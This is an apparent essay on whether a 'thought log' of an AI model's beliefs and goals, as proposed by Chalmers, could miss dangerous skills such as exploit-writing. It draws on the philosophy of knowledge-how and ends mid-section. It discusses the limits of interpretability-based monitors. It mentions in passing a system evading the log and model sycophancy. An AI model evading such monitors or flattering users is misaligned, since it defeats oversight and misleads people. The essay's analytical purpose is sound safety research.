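# Dangerous AI capabilities as skills: what a record of a model's beliefs and goals could miss

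## Facts, skills and a log of what a model believes and wants

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can understand, what an AI system is doing. Much of its appeal for safety comes from the hope that researchers could read a system's beliefs and goals, and so catch a dangerous plan before the system carried it out. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) develops this idea into a proposal called thought logging, which would keep a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states. He does not ask whether such a record would also show what the system can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers or talking people out of their money.

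Suppose a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is working inside a company's network, and its log has two entries. One records the goal of gaining access to a server. The other records a confident judgment that a program on that server mishandles very long inputs. A security team could learn from this log what the model is trying to do and which weakness it has noticed, but not whether it can write an exploit, meaning code that uses the weakness to gain access. Many people who read security bulletins hold the same kind of beliefs about such flaws but could not write an exploit even if they had a month.

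### Terms

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the door is locked". Philosophers generally take propositions to be whatever sentences express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing that a proposition is true, or wanting or intending it to be true. Two people can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when a burglar fears that the door is locked and the owner hopes that it is.

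Knowledge-that is knowledge of a fact, such as that Ithaca is in New York State. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, defines knowledge-how as the knowledge a person has when they know how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Gilbert Ryle made the distinction central to philosophy in 1949, and philosophers still dispute how the two are related (*Knowledge How*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Intellectualists hold that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that, which Ryle and other anti-intellectualists deny. Whether an AI system has knowledge-how at all is a separate question. Lavagnoli Gonzalez (2026), in *Knowing How in the Age of Machines*, asks whether deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, yields practical knowledge or only rote skill, though a working exploit does the same damage to a server either way.

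AI researchers have a pair of terms of their own. A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do when free to choose. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For capabilities they take over a standard formula from psychometrics, the science of mental testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

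Here θ is the model's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply failure gives way to success as ability rises. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and more ability always helps. A propensity needs another formula, because a model can have too much of one. The team therefore multiplies two such curves:

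P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between the lower limit b_l and the upper limit b_u. Without the upper limit, this is the same as the capability formula. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance has the highest average payoff, $15. A reckless model goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so both choose badly even if they can calculate the average payoffs.

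*PropensityBench* (2026), a set of safety tests, is based on the same distinction, put more plainly as the difference between what a model can do and what it would do. A record of a model's goals is mostly relevant to what it would do, while the exploit question is about what it can do.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units arranged in layers, with a number called a weight on each connection between units. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the network's outputs, so they hold whatever the model got from training. In ordinary use they stay fixed. When text comes in, the network multiplies and adds its way through the layers. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with every word and reflect what the model is doing at that moment. The network uses the last of them to calculate a probability for each possible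 next word. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out a computation.

### The thought log

Chalmers argues for logging a model's attitudes because concepts alone reveal too little. If a researcher finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a model, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a whole proposition is not enough, because a model that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Likewise, a model may believe that lenders often refuse some group of people without aiming for them to be refused. People explain and predict one another's behavior by combining beliefs with desires, and Chalmers expects that they will need to understand AI systems in much the same way.

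A second system would produce the log. It would take in computational facts about the model, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and output a list of the model's attitudes over time. Chalmers's sample log, which he calls ultra-simple, has four entries from a chess game. The first is the goal of winning the game. The second is a judgment that moving the queen to f8 will win, with a credence (a subjective probability) of 0.8. These two lead to the third entry, a new goal of moving the queen to f8, and the fourth is the move itself.

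This log leaves out the player's skill at chess. Any beginner has the goal of winning, and making a queen move takes no talent once the player has decided on it. All the skill went into judging that the move wins, and the log records only the result of that judgment, with a number attached. A weak player could lose the game with the same four entries in the log, including the 0.8.

Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log would never end. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to the most significant attitudes, those that meet some criterion, or those active at the time. The last option relies on the philosophical distinction between "occurrent" and "dispositional" attitudes. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given moment, and in a neural network they would be in the activations. Dispositional attitudes would be in the weights, and a system holds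 them even when it isn't using them, just as Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep.

Chalmers also extends the notion of an attitude beyond sentences. A mouse has something like a map of its surroundings, which can be right or wrong even though nobody could translate it into a list of statements. Chalmers counts such states as "generalized propositional attitudes", whose content a theorist might specify as a spatial structure or as a set of possible worlds. He includes even a thermostat, which represents the present temperature and has a goal of 70 degrees, and this lets him set aside the argument over whether AI systems have minds. He writes that some contents may have no expression in any existing language, so the log may need new notation and may still capture them imperfectly. The thought log is therefore not limited to English sentences, and it would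 be unfair to object that skills do not fit in it on the assumption that it is.

Two proposed extensions would capture some of the chess skill that the log misses. *Reason logging* would link earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to form, so the judgment about the queen might trace back to a judgment that the enemy king has no escape. *Mechanism logging* would note which internal mechanisms are responsible for an attitude. But as Chalmers defines them, both add information to logged attitudes. If part of a network goes from input to output with no belief or goal along the way, the log has no entry for either extension to add to.

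Chalmers doesn't discuss skill in the paper, which he calls a rough draft. None of the dozen objections and questions at the end is about know-how. The closest is about perception, whose contents may be too rich for language. He suggests giving the interpreter the experience itself or settling for something thinner, such as a mathematical specification of redness. He also concedes that thought logging "doesn't remotely guarantee AI safety", because a sophisticated system could evade the log. But the log could also miss a skill that the system did nothing to hide.

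### How a log could miss a skill

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a second network to break a model's activations down into millions of separate features, one of which was active when the model was being sycophantic, that is, flattering its user. Chalmers observes that a model can behave this way while its concept of sycophancy is inactive, or even if it has no such concept. He takes sycophancy to be more like a disposition or a character trait. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also list it among propensities, so the remark is strictly about what a model tends to do. But it also applies to ability, since some people are very good at flattery without ever having thought about how it works.

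A system can sometimes do something even though none of its attitudes represents how to do it. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) explains this using an anecdote from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A programmer said of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program stated that aim. Cummins shows how this can happen with a hypothetical program that considers its weaker pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, the program will keep bringing its queen out too early, even though it contains no instruction to do so.

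Bringing the queen out early is a bad habit, but Cummins makes the same point about real competence. A novice whose toaster is dead recalls that appliances need power and infers that the plug should be checked. An expert just checks the plug. A repair program could hold the expert's rule in memory, where it can reason about the rule and revise it, or it could merely execute the rule. Cummins argues that a program that merely executes the rule no more believes it than a rubber band believes that it should stretch when pulled, so a system can have a skill without knowing the sorts of things that skilled people know. He was writing about hand-built programs. A neural network has no written instructions, and the nearest counterpart is its weights, which it applies without having to represent them. How far his argument applies to networks depends on what they turn out to represent about their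 own methods.

Dennett would draw a different conclusion. On his theory, to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that an observer can capture by attributing the belief, so a log built on his principles would contain the entry about the queen after all. But that entry comes from watching the program play. Such a log could likewise list exploit-writing only once the model's behaviour had given evidence of it, which makes the log a performance test. It would also face an old problem that *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises against thought logging in particular. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit a system equally well, and the log's contents would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

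In other cases the system does represent how to do the thing, but no sentence can convey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a swimming instructor who points at someone in the water and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil correctly believes this but may still drown if thrown into the pool. Many intellectualists reply that the swimmer knows the same proposition in a practical way that the pupil lacks. If they are right, the log entry for both would be "that is a way to swim", and a reader could not tell which of them can swim. Chalmers's openness to new notation helps here, at least in principle, because the content exists and a better log could record it.

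The model may also have knowledge that it isn't using. A model helping with a recipe has no use for what it knows about memory errors, so a log of its active attitudes during that conversation will cover only the recipe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains stored beliefs by comparison with an athletic ability, since it is true that Corina runs a six-minute mile even while she is asleep. This gap is the easiest to close, because researchers can take the log while the model is working on an exploit, or query its stored attitudes directly if they think of the right query. Changing when the log is taken or how it is written won't help, though, if there was never an attitude to record.

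A log could miss a skill in any of these ways and still record the goal of using it. A monitor that detects the goal "gain access to the server" can stop the model without knowing how it would have broken in. But this safeguard works only if the model has a recognisably harmful goal when it uses the skill to do harm. Sycophancy seems not to need one. Neither does writing code for a user who plans a break-in, since the model's only goal may be to finish the code. A company deciding whether to release a model, or how closely to guard its weights, also needs to know what the model could do in someone else's hands, and the model's goals at a given time don't determine that.

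### The challenge of the Go program

AI safety researchers were arguing about this several years before Chalmers's paper. In *Challenge*, Daniel Filan (2021) invited readers of an online forum to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The best public program at the time was KataGo, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. To succeed, a person would have to predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy. They would also have to be able to write a new program that played the same way without copying the numbers in its network.

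Many of the replies to Filan's challenge were sceptical. One commenter, interstice, pointed out that much of the program's knowledge might amount to a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board that happens to predict who wins. Those 20,000 weights may not reduce to anything shorter. Commenters also discussed chess endgame tables, giant lists that give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the tables are fairly straightforward if one accepts a huge object that people can read piece by piece. Each line is a plain proposition ("position X is a win for white"), and together the lines amount to perfect play. So at least one skill consists entirely of facts that anyone can read, but reading them hardly improves a person's endgame play.

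Richard Ngo, another researcher, objected to the word "know". He wrote that on some readings the goal looked wildly unmanageable, like trying to turn a human athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of propositions. Filan answered that the knowledge should include the athlete's instincts, but that the propositions could look like "it's a good idea to do x in case y". Ngo thought this sounded like a call to revive the AI of earlier decades, when programmers wrote out a system's rules by hand. He also worried that several safety plans had come to rely on very optimistic expectations of interpretability. Filan granted that the project would take a massive, heroic effort, and said he would be surprised to see it done in under ten person-years.

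Filan's formula works grammatically, since a rule about what to do in a given situation is a proposition, but it leaves the difficulty of specifying y. For a tennis player returning a serve, y includes the height of the toss, the turn of the server's shoulder and many other cues the player has never named. For a Go program, y may be a sum over 20,000 features, in which case the shortest accurate statement of the rule is the part of the network that computes it.

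## Arguments that skill is not knowledge of facts

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argued that skill does not consist of knowing truths of the form "whenever so and so, then such and such", a formula very like Filan's. He said that a person could know such truths well enough to teach them and still be a hopeless cook or driver, while a clever cook might never have considered any of them.

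Ryle held that a chef who cooks intelligently does only one thing, and does it in a skilful manner. He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently means first considering a proposition about what to do and then acting on it. On that view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. A few years later, in *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) pointed to witty people, who know how to make good jokes but have no recipe for them.

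According to the legend, an act of considering comes before every intelligent action, whereas intellectualism is a view about what knowledge-how is. *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* (Small 2017) argues that critics misread Ryle when they treat intellectualism as his main target. The difference between the legend and intellectualism matters for thought logging. A log of active attitudes would record the acts of considering, so Ryle's arguments bear on it directly. They bear less on a log of stored attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, his denial that intelligence needs such inner acts is not an argument that it can do without inner states of grasping a proposition.

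A log could include skills, despite Ryle's remark that a camera cannot separately record a clown's skill at tumbling. His reason was that a skill is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass, and so "of the wrong logical type to be seen or unseen, recorded or unrecorded". But anyone can write "brittle" on a box of glasses, and Chalmers's log can include stored beliefs, which are dispositions too. Such an entry is a claim about what would happen under various conditions, and one event rarely settles whether it is true. To find out whether a soldier's bull's-eye was luck, Ryle would look at his next few shots, his past record and the advice he gives his neighbour.

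### The regress

Ryle's best-known argument is that the legend would make it impossible to start doing anything. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) explains the problem with the example of an instruction manual. Someone who follows a manual has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If that took a second manual, and reading the second took a third, nobody would ever assemble anything. People must therefore have some skills they can use without instructions.

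The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version aimed at intellectualism itself:

1. Anyone who does something employs their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowledge-how is knowledge of some proposition. (This is intellectualism, which the argument assumes in order to refute it.)
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate the proposition.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself something that a person does.

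To open a door, then, a person must contemplate a proposition about opening doors. But contemplating is also an action, so it requires knowing how to contemplate. That knowledge is knowledge of another proposition, which the person must also contemplate, and so on without end. Since people do open doors, at least one premise is false, and the anti-intellectualist rejects the second.

Ryle had a further reason to think that considering a proposition takes intelligence. A hero about to rescue a drowning man has to think of a relevant maxim rather than a cooking recipe or a rule of logic. Because the maxim will be general, he also has to see how it applies to his situation.

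In a 1975 reply, Carl Ginet attacked the premise about contemplation. When he leaves a room, he automatically turns the knob and pushes, and in doing so he exercises his knowledge that this opens the door, without having to put the proposition into words, even silently. Ginet concluded that people can act on facts without contemplating them, just as Ryle said they could exercise skills.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, two leading intellectualists, instead restrict the first premise to intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light need not intentionally contemplate the proposition that the light is red, so contemplating it requires no further knowledge-how and the regress stops. Alva Noë objected that the driver might contemplate it intentionally but unconsciously. That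 is possible, but there is little reason to think it happens every time someone uses a piece of knowledge.

In *Regarding a Regress*, Cath (2013) constructed a version of Ryle's regress argument that doesn't rely on contemplation. Its third premise is that anyone who employs knowledge of a proposition also employs separate knowledge of how to employ it. Ginet's door example doesn't refute this premise, because he does employ his knowledge about the knob. Cath considers this the most plausible form of the regress but argues that it still fails. Intellectualists can reply that employing knowledge of a fact is more like a reflex than an action. They can also reply that if using such knowledge always takes know-how, then using know-how should take more know-how, and Ryle would face a regress too.

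In *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, Weatherson (2017) answers the charge against Ryle by arguing that skills are dispositions and that "Dispositions stop regresses." When someone strikes a string that is disposed to sound middle C, for example, nothing has to come between the strike and the note. Weatherson grants that knowledge of facts may also be a disposition, and so could stop a regress in theory, but he doubts that it often does in practice.

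Weatherson's own regress is about intelligence, and it does not require that anyone act intentionally:

1. Before any intelligent action, the agent must trigger a representation of relevant knowledge.
2. Triggering a representation, when done well, is itself an intelligent action.
3. Some public actions, such as moves in chess, are intelligent.

Stanley rejects the second premise. He argues that people trigger representations automatically, so they can do it well or poorly but not intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson replies that forgetting a friend's birthday is both automatic and stupid. He rejects the first premise instead, concluding that people perform some intelligent actions without first triggering a representation. Intellectualists can reply to such arguments that the regress requires knowledge-how to guide every step, but a performance can be evidence of knowledge-how without being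 guided by it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age.

Weatherson's example of Bob is harder to answer. Bob is working on a puzzle about functions on the rational numbers (fractions). He knows that it often helps to turn such puzzles into ones about pairs of whole numbers, and if asked whether that might help here, he would immediately say yes. But nobody asks, the idea never occurs to him, and he fails to solve the puzzle. He has the knowledge but lacks the skill of bringing it to mind. Weatherson concludes that this skill is not identical to knowledge of any fact. He accepts that people often acquire skills by learning facts, as mathematics students do, and he leaves open whether some skills consist of knowledge in a looser sense.

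Small makes a related case against Stanley, who holds that automatic mechanisms apply what a person knows. A woman may know that she can open a door by turning the knob, kicking the door or dropping a hint to an admirer. She can be clever or stupid both in choosing among these and in carrying out her choice. If she doesn't know her own strength, for example, she may pull the knob off. If automatic mechanisms do the choosing and the carrying out, the facts she knows do not explain why she opened the door well. *Problems with Intellectualism* (2013) likewise argues that Stanley's way of stopping the regress leaves him without an adequate account of skilled action.

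If any version of the regress argument is sound, every skill depends at some point on competent steps that the agent doesn't take by considering a proposition, and a log of considered propositions would omit them. The same omission follows from Ginet's reply. He defends intellectualism by conceding that people use knowledge they are not contemplating, so a log of what he was contemplating as he left the room would not include the knob. A log of a network's activations might do better, because knowledge in use should leave some trace in them even if nothing corresponds to contemplating it. Bob's case presents the opposite problem, because a full log of his stored beliefs would include the trick about whole numbers, and its reader would wrongly expect him to solve the puzzle.

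The regress has little force against machines as an argument about what is possible. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that in a computer it stops at built-in causal processes. A program may look up one rule to apply another, but the processor eventually carries out basic operations without looking anything up. Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, replies that this only shows that computers are a poor model of intelligent activity. She may be right about intelligence, and Ryle himself refused to call a clock intelligent for keeping good time. But a program that breaks into a server creates the same security problem whether or not it counts as intelligent.

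Bob's trouble also applies to models, because it comes from limited time and attention, not from anything specific to people. Weatherson observes that a player of a simple game can go through every option and needs no skill in deciding where to start. Even a chess position usually allows fewer than a hundred moves. But nobody could go through every possible reply to a remark, or every input an attacker might send to a program. A model looking for a weakness in a large program has to start somewhere, and a list of the facts it knows about software does not determine where it will start.

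### Lewis Carroll's pupil

Ryle took another regress from an 1895 puzzle by Lewis Carroll, who was a logician as well as a children's author:

1. A pupil can understand the premises and the conclusion of an argument without seeing that the conclusion follows.
2. The teacher can add the proposition "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true", and the pupil can accept that too and still not see it. The same goes for every further proposition of this type.
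3. So what the pupil lacks is not another proposition.
4. So to know a rule of inference is to know how to do something, which is to get from some truths to others.

The usual reply is that the pupil has not understood the premises. On one controversial theory of meaning, part of understanding the word "if" is being disposed to conclude q from "p" and "if p then q", so a pupil who never does so has not understood them. A simpler possibility is that he accepts the rule in general but doesn't grant that it applies to this argument.

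A broader reply is that Carroll's puzzle makes knowledge of facts look more inert than it is. Weatherson agrees with Stanley that knowing something is more than having a sentence stored in a box in the brain. Ryle would have agreed. He described someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but cannot use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village on the way, and said that this person no longer really knows the distance. He called this museum-possession of knowledge, as opposed to workshop-possession. John Hyman goes further and defines knowledge of a fact as the ability to be guided by it, which he thinks makes a separate category of knowledge-how unnecessary. *Hyman, Ryle, and the Unity of Knowledge* (2025) defends Ryle against Hyman, partly by arguing that Ryle discussed two notions of knowledge-that and endorsed only one.

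In *Knowing how to reason logically*, Besson criticizes Ryle's alternative, which is that the competent reasoner has a skill, a disposition that shows itself in many different ways. Besson argues that this account does not explain how ordinary reasoners exercise their knowledge when they reason, and does little to help them avoid Carroll's regress. Besson's own alternative stays close to Ryle's in spirit. *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress* (2019) rejects a regress argument of this type outright and defends the view that knowing a logical rule is being in a cognitive state.

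Suppose a log contains the entries "this program mishandles inputs longer than 256 characters" and "this input has 300 characters". A human reader will conclude that the program will mishandle the input. The model may or may not, and adding an entry for the rule of inference would not settle whether it does. Something has to apply the entries, and if Ryle is right, that something is not another entry. If Hyman is right, an entry that records knowledge already implies some ability to use it, but then whoever compiles the log has to test for that ability before writing the entry. Besson's criticism is a reason not to stop there, because calling the missing part a skill does not explain how it works.

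This argument depends less on human nature than Ryle's others. A list of sentences does nothing in any computer until some procedure operates on it. In an ordinary program, an engineer can read that procedure. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) counts a constant in a program as knowing-that and an algorithm as knowing-how, and describes code as the first medium in which the machine that reads written know-how also executes it. A log that included the algorithm would contain the skill, and anyone with a suitable computer could run the algorithm. But a trained network has no such separate text. The same weights hold its facts and apply them, and only research on its circuits can show whether the part that applies them has a readable description.

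### The swimmer

Ryle asked his audience to imagine a clever chess player who generously tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim at the right moment, and if he does he may not see how to use it. The swimming pupil of the previous section is the modern version of this case, and it makes the argument easier to state:

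1. If intellectualism is true, then to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way in which one could swim oneself.
2. The pupil knows this about the stroke that the instructor points to.
3. The pupil does not know how to swim.
4. So intellectualism is false.

Besides the appeal to a practical way of representing the stroke, Stanley has considered a reply based on an ambiguity in "could". The instructor's sentence may mean that the pupil could swim like that after training, or that he could now, in his present physical state. The pupil knows only that he could do it after training. Knowing how to swim would require knowing that he could do it now, and that is false.

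Ephraim Glick's variant is meant to rule out this reply. Mary is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory and forgets how she swims, while her physical state stays the same. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her, truly, that she can swim that way in her present state. She now has the knowledge Stanley asked for, but she would still drown. An intellectualist could object that memory depends on the brain, so Mary's physical state has changed and what she learns from the recording is false. But if "she can swim that way now" is true only of someone who has not forgotten how, then its truth already depends on the know-how it was supposed to explain.

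If the argument is sound, more exact wording will not make the log a reliable record of the model's skills. The log could contain the entry "I can write this exploit" even if the model cannot write it, just as Mary could hold her new belief and still sink.

How far this applies to a language model depends on the task. If the product is text, a model that can spell out in full how to do the task can do it, since a complete and correct statement of an exploit is the exploit. Swimming is different because a body still has to carry out the stroke, however completely it has been described. A model that can only recognise a working exploit still can't write one, like the pupil at the poolside who can recognise the right stroke but can't swim it. Weatherson notes that the same is true of people and words, since it is much easier to recognise someone else's clever retort than to come up with one.

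Philosophers on nearly all sides agree about another case, which may matter more for safety than the swimmer. Katherine Hawley imagined Susie, who wants to annoy Joe and believes that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but her tapping on the cigarette packet drives him mad. She does this whenever she smokes, without noticing. Susie can annoy Joe whenever she tries, but she doesn't know how to annoy him, so ability is not enough for knowledge-how. An accurate log of her attitudes would contain the goal of annoying Joe and a false belief about what works. A model could likewise be persuasive with a mistaken theory of persuasion or none at all. Even if intellectualists are right that knowledge-how consists of knowledge of facts, a company testing a model for dangerous abilities also has to worry about abilities like Susie's, which exist without knowledge-how.

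### Degrees of skill

Ryle's last argument starts from the way people talk about learning:

1. A person can know how to do something in part, or know it better than someone else does.
2. Nobody knows a single fact in part. A boy may know some of the counties of England and not others, but either he knows that Sussex is one of them or he doesn't.
3. So knowledge-how is not knowledge of a fact.

Ryle added that a teacher can tell someone a fact in a moment but can teach a skill only gradually, through practice and criticism. It makes sense to ask at what moment someone learned that a war had ended, but not at what moment they learned to play chess.

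Carlotta Pavese replies that even knowledge that plainly consists of facts comes in degrees. Someone who knows that certain people came to a party knows in part who came, and one guest can give a better answer to that question than another. In the same way, a person may know part of the answer to "how does one swim?", or a better answer than someone else knows. On this view, learning is gradual because the answer has many parts and takes practice to master. This deals with Ryle's point about how people talk, but it assumes that each improvement in a swimmer's stroke adds or improves part of an answer.

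If Ryle is right, a log in which each entry is either present or absent cannot show how good a model is at anything. Adding credences would not help, because a weak chess player may be as confident as a strong one. Such a log has no number like θ, the ability in the formula from psychometrics. If Pavese is right, the number and quality of entries in a sufficiently detailed log could reveal the level of skill, but only to a reader who knows what a complete answer looks like, and for writing exploits that reader would already have to be an expert.

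The contrast between imparting and instilling fits human learners better than it fits networks. During training, a network can acquire a fact as gradually as a skill. After training, a user can give the model a new fact in one sentence, and can sometimes get it to do a new task by including a few worked examples in the same message, all without changing any weights. Ryle's observation that skill comes in degrees holds however the skill is learned. For example, two models can attempt the same exploit and succeed at different rates.

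## Arguments that skill is knowledge of facts, and what each view predicts for a log

For about half a century most philosophers sided with Ryle. Then in 2001 Stanley and Williamson revived intellectualism with an argument about the grammar of "knows how". If they are right, anyone who knows how to swim knows some fact, and a log of attitudes could record that knowledge.

### The argument from grammar

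"Mary knows how to swim" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and the newspaper sentence plainly reports knowledge of a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in steps that come to this:

1. In sentences of this form, the words after "knows" express a question, such as where to find a newspaper or how to swim.
2. Someone knows where to find a newspaper if and only if they know a proposition that answers the question.
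3. "Knows how" follows the same rule.
4. So Mary knows how to swim if and only if she knows a proposition that answers the question of how to swim.

The question must be how Mary herself could swim, rather than how people in general swim or how she ought to. One answer is enough, just as a cook with a single recipe knows how to make pasta. So Mary knows, of some way of swimming, that she could swim that way. Stanley and Williamson add that she must think of this fact "under a practical mode of presentation" (quoted in Bzdak 2008, *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*). They need this clause to deal with the pupil at the poolside.

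Some critics object that the argument relies too much on English. French and Italian speakers say the equivalent of "Marie knows to swim", with no question word. Stanley replies that the question word is there but unspoken. That reply does not work for Russian, which has a verb for knowing how, *umet'*, that never takes a question or a that-clause. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows (*znaet*) how to play the piano but does not *umet'* play it. An intellectualist can answer that John knows how one plays the piano but not how to play it himself. They can also argue that a correct translation is true in the same circumstances as the original, so whatever holds of the English sentence holds of the Russian one. But by the same reasoning, if the Russian verb reports an ability, so does its English translation.

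Other critics deny that "how to swim" expresses a question. In "I ate what I was given for dinner", the phrase "what I was given for dinner" refers to some food, and "how to swim" might likewise refer to a way of swimming. Knowing how to swim would then resemble knowing Paris, which also comes in degrees. But people naturally say that someone has always known how to swim and never wondered how, which suggests that "how to swim" does express a question, since people wonder about questions.

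Grammar can show at most what people mean when they say that someone knows how to swim, not what a swimmer's brain or a model's weights contain. Intellectualists reply that philosophers also rely on ordinary speech when they treat beliefs and desires as attitudes to propositions. That is true, and it is one reason Chalmers expects that researchers will have to refine those categories to fit AI systems.

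### The argument from intentional action

Intellectualists have another argument, which does not depend on language:

1. Anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it.
2. Anyone who does something intentionally also knows, of some means, that it is a means of doing it.
3. The best explanation of why these go together is that knowing how to do something consists, at least in part, in knowing of some means that it works.

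Examples of luck support the second premise. Nobody can intentionally win a fair lottery, and a person who cuts the right wire by chance has not intentionally defused the bomb. Kieran Setiya's counterexample is a person who has recovered from paralysis but does not believe it. This person can still intentionally clench a fist by trying to, without believing that it will work. Carlotta Pavese replies that the person may consider success probable enough for that to count as knowledge. The third step looks weaker to me than either premise, because practice could produce both the skill and the knowledge of means without one consisting in the other.

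Both arguments also require the swimmer to know the relevant fact, not just believe it. Yuri Cath imagines Charlie, who learns to change a light bulb from the only accurate page in a book of misleading instructions. Charlie seems to know how to change a bulb, but his belief is true only by luck, and philosophers usually deny that such beliefs are knowledge. Stanley replies that people are just as willing to say that someone knows the answer to other questions by luck. For example, a teacher hands out notes with the names of cities, and one child happens to get "Vienna", the right answer to a question about Austria. This dispute matters little for a log, which would record Charlie's true belief either way.

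Ability that nobody exercises on purpose matters more. In Hawley's example, Susie can annoy Joe whenever she tries, but only because she has an unnoticed habit of tapping on her cigarette packet. Philosophers usually explain her lack of know-how by saying that she cannot annoy him intentionally. Many on both sides therefore hold that a person knows how to do something if and only if they have the ability to do it intentionally. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities has no reason to consider only intentional ones, because a model that talks people out of their savings through a habit of phrasing does as much harm as one that chooses its words deliberately.

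Ability without know-how can fail when circumstances change. Susie loses her ability in a room where she cannot smoke, since she would not think of tapping on the table instead. A tester can find out how far an ability depends on such accidents by changing the circumstances. But a fragile ability still does harm wherever the circumstances it needs are common.

Early intellectualists also argued that know-how can exist without ability. Their example was a pianist who loses her arms in an accident and still knows how to play. Their opponents say that she keeps a general ability to play and lacks only the means to exercise it. On either view, a tester who judged her by whether she can play now would underestimate what she knows. A tester would likewise underestimate a model denied the tools it needs to run code.

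Know-how may belong to a group. Two people can make risotto together even if only one of them knows how to season it. If several models divided up a break-in this way, none of their logs would contain the whole method.

### Knowing a fact in a practical way

The pupil at the poolside knows that the stroke is a way to swim, so intellectualists have to say what the pupil lacks. Stanley and Williamson answer that it is a practical mode of presentation. A mode of presentation is a way of having something in mind. Pavese's *Practical Representation* gives the example of a table that one person sees and another only hears about. They know the same fact under different modes. Being told about the table does not give the second person what the first gets from seeing it, and being told about the stroke may likewise fail to give the pupil what a swimmer has.

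John Koethe suspected that this answer assumes the know-how it is supposed to explain. If all we can say about the practical mode is that swimmers have it and pupils don't, the theory explains nothing. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes cannot solve the problem of the pupil. The answer also faces a dilemma. If thinking of the stroke in the practical way requires an ability to swim, that ability, rather than knowledge of a fact, seems to explain the skill. If it doesn't, a person could think of the stroke in the practical way and still be unable to swim.

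Pavese replies in *Practical Senses* (2015) by modeling practical modes on the meanings of computer programs. "Sense" is Gottlob Frege's term for the way an expression picks something out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus but have different senses. A program determines an output much as a sense determines what an expression refers to. A program is practical because it breaks a task into operations the system running it can already carry out, and combines them in ways the system can also manage.

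Suppose a machine can add and count but has no operation for multiplying. It can still multiply 3 by 4 with this program:

1. Start with a total of 0.
2. Add 3 to the total.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has been done four times, then give the total.

A machine that represents multiplication in this way can multiply, and no step requires it to know how already. But the same three lines are as useless to a machine that cannot add as the instructor's remark is to the pupil.

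This largely answers Koethe's charge, because it explains a complex ability by simpler ones. But the machine has the simplest abilities without any underlying knowledge of facts, and an anti-intellectualist can fairly say that Ryle was right about those. Critics such as Ellen Fridland add that skilled movement depends on motor representations that involve no concepts. Pavese accepts this and counts motor representations as practical representations too, since they also break a task into basic operations.

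The program model is encouraging for thought logging because engineers can write programs down and read them. The reader would also need a list of the operations the network can already perform, and it is hard to say what belongs on that list. At the lowest level, a network only multiplies, adds and applies a few other simple functions, so its program for writing exploits, written in those operations, would be the network itself. A step such as "find where the program copies input into memory" is much easier to read, but carrying it out is itself a skill. Research on circuits would have to determine whether networks contain steps of a useful size between these two levels.

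Stanley points out that even an inarticulate boxer can act out a move and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer has stated a true proposition, but a log containing only those words would not help anyone who had not seen the move.

### Knowing that some plan works

Logicians can express the difference between knowing that there is a solution and having one. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, traces their method to Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the logic of knowledge in 1962. Let K mean "I know that", let ∃x mean "there is an x such that", and let M(x, b) mean that x murdered b. Then compare:

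K∃x M(x, b)

∃x K M(x, b)

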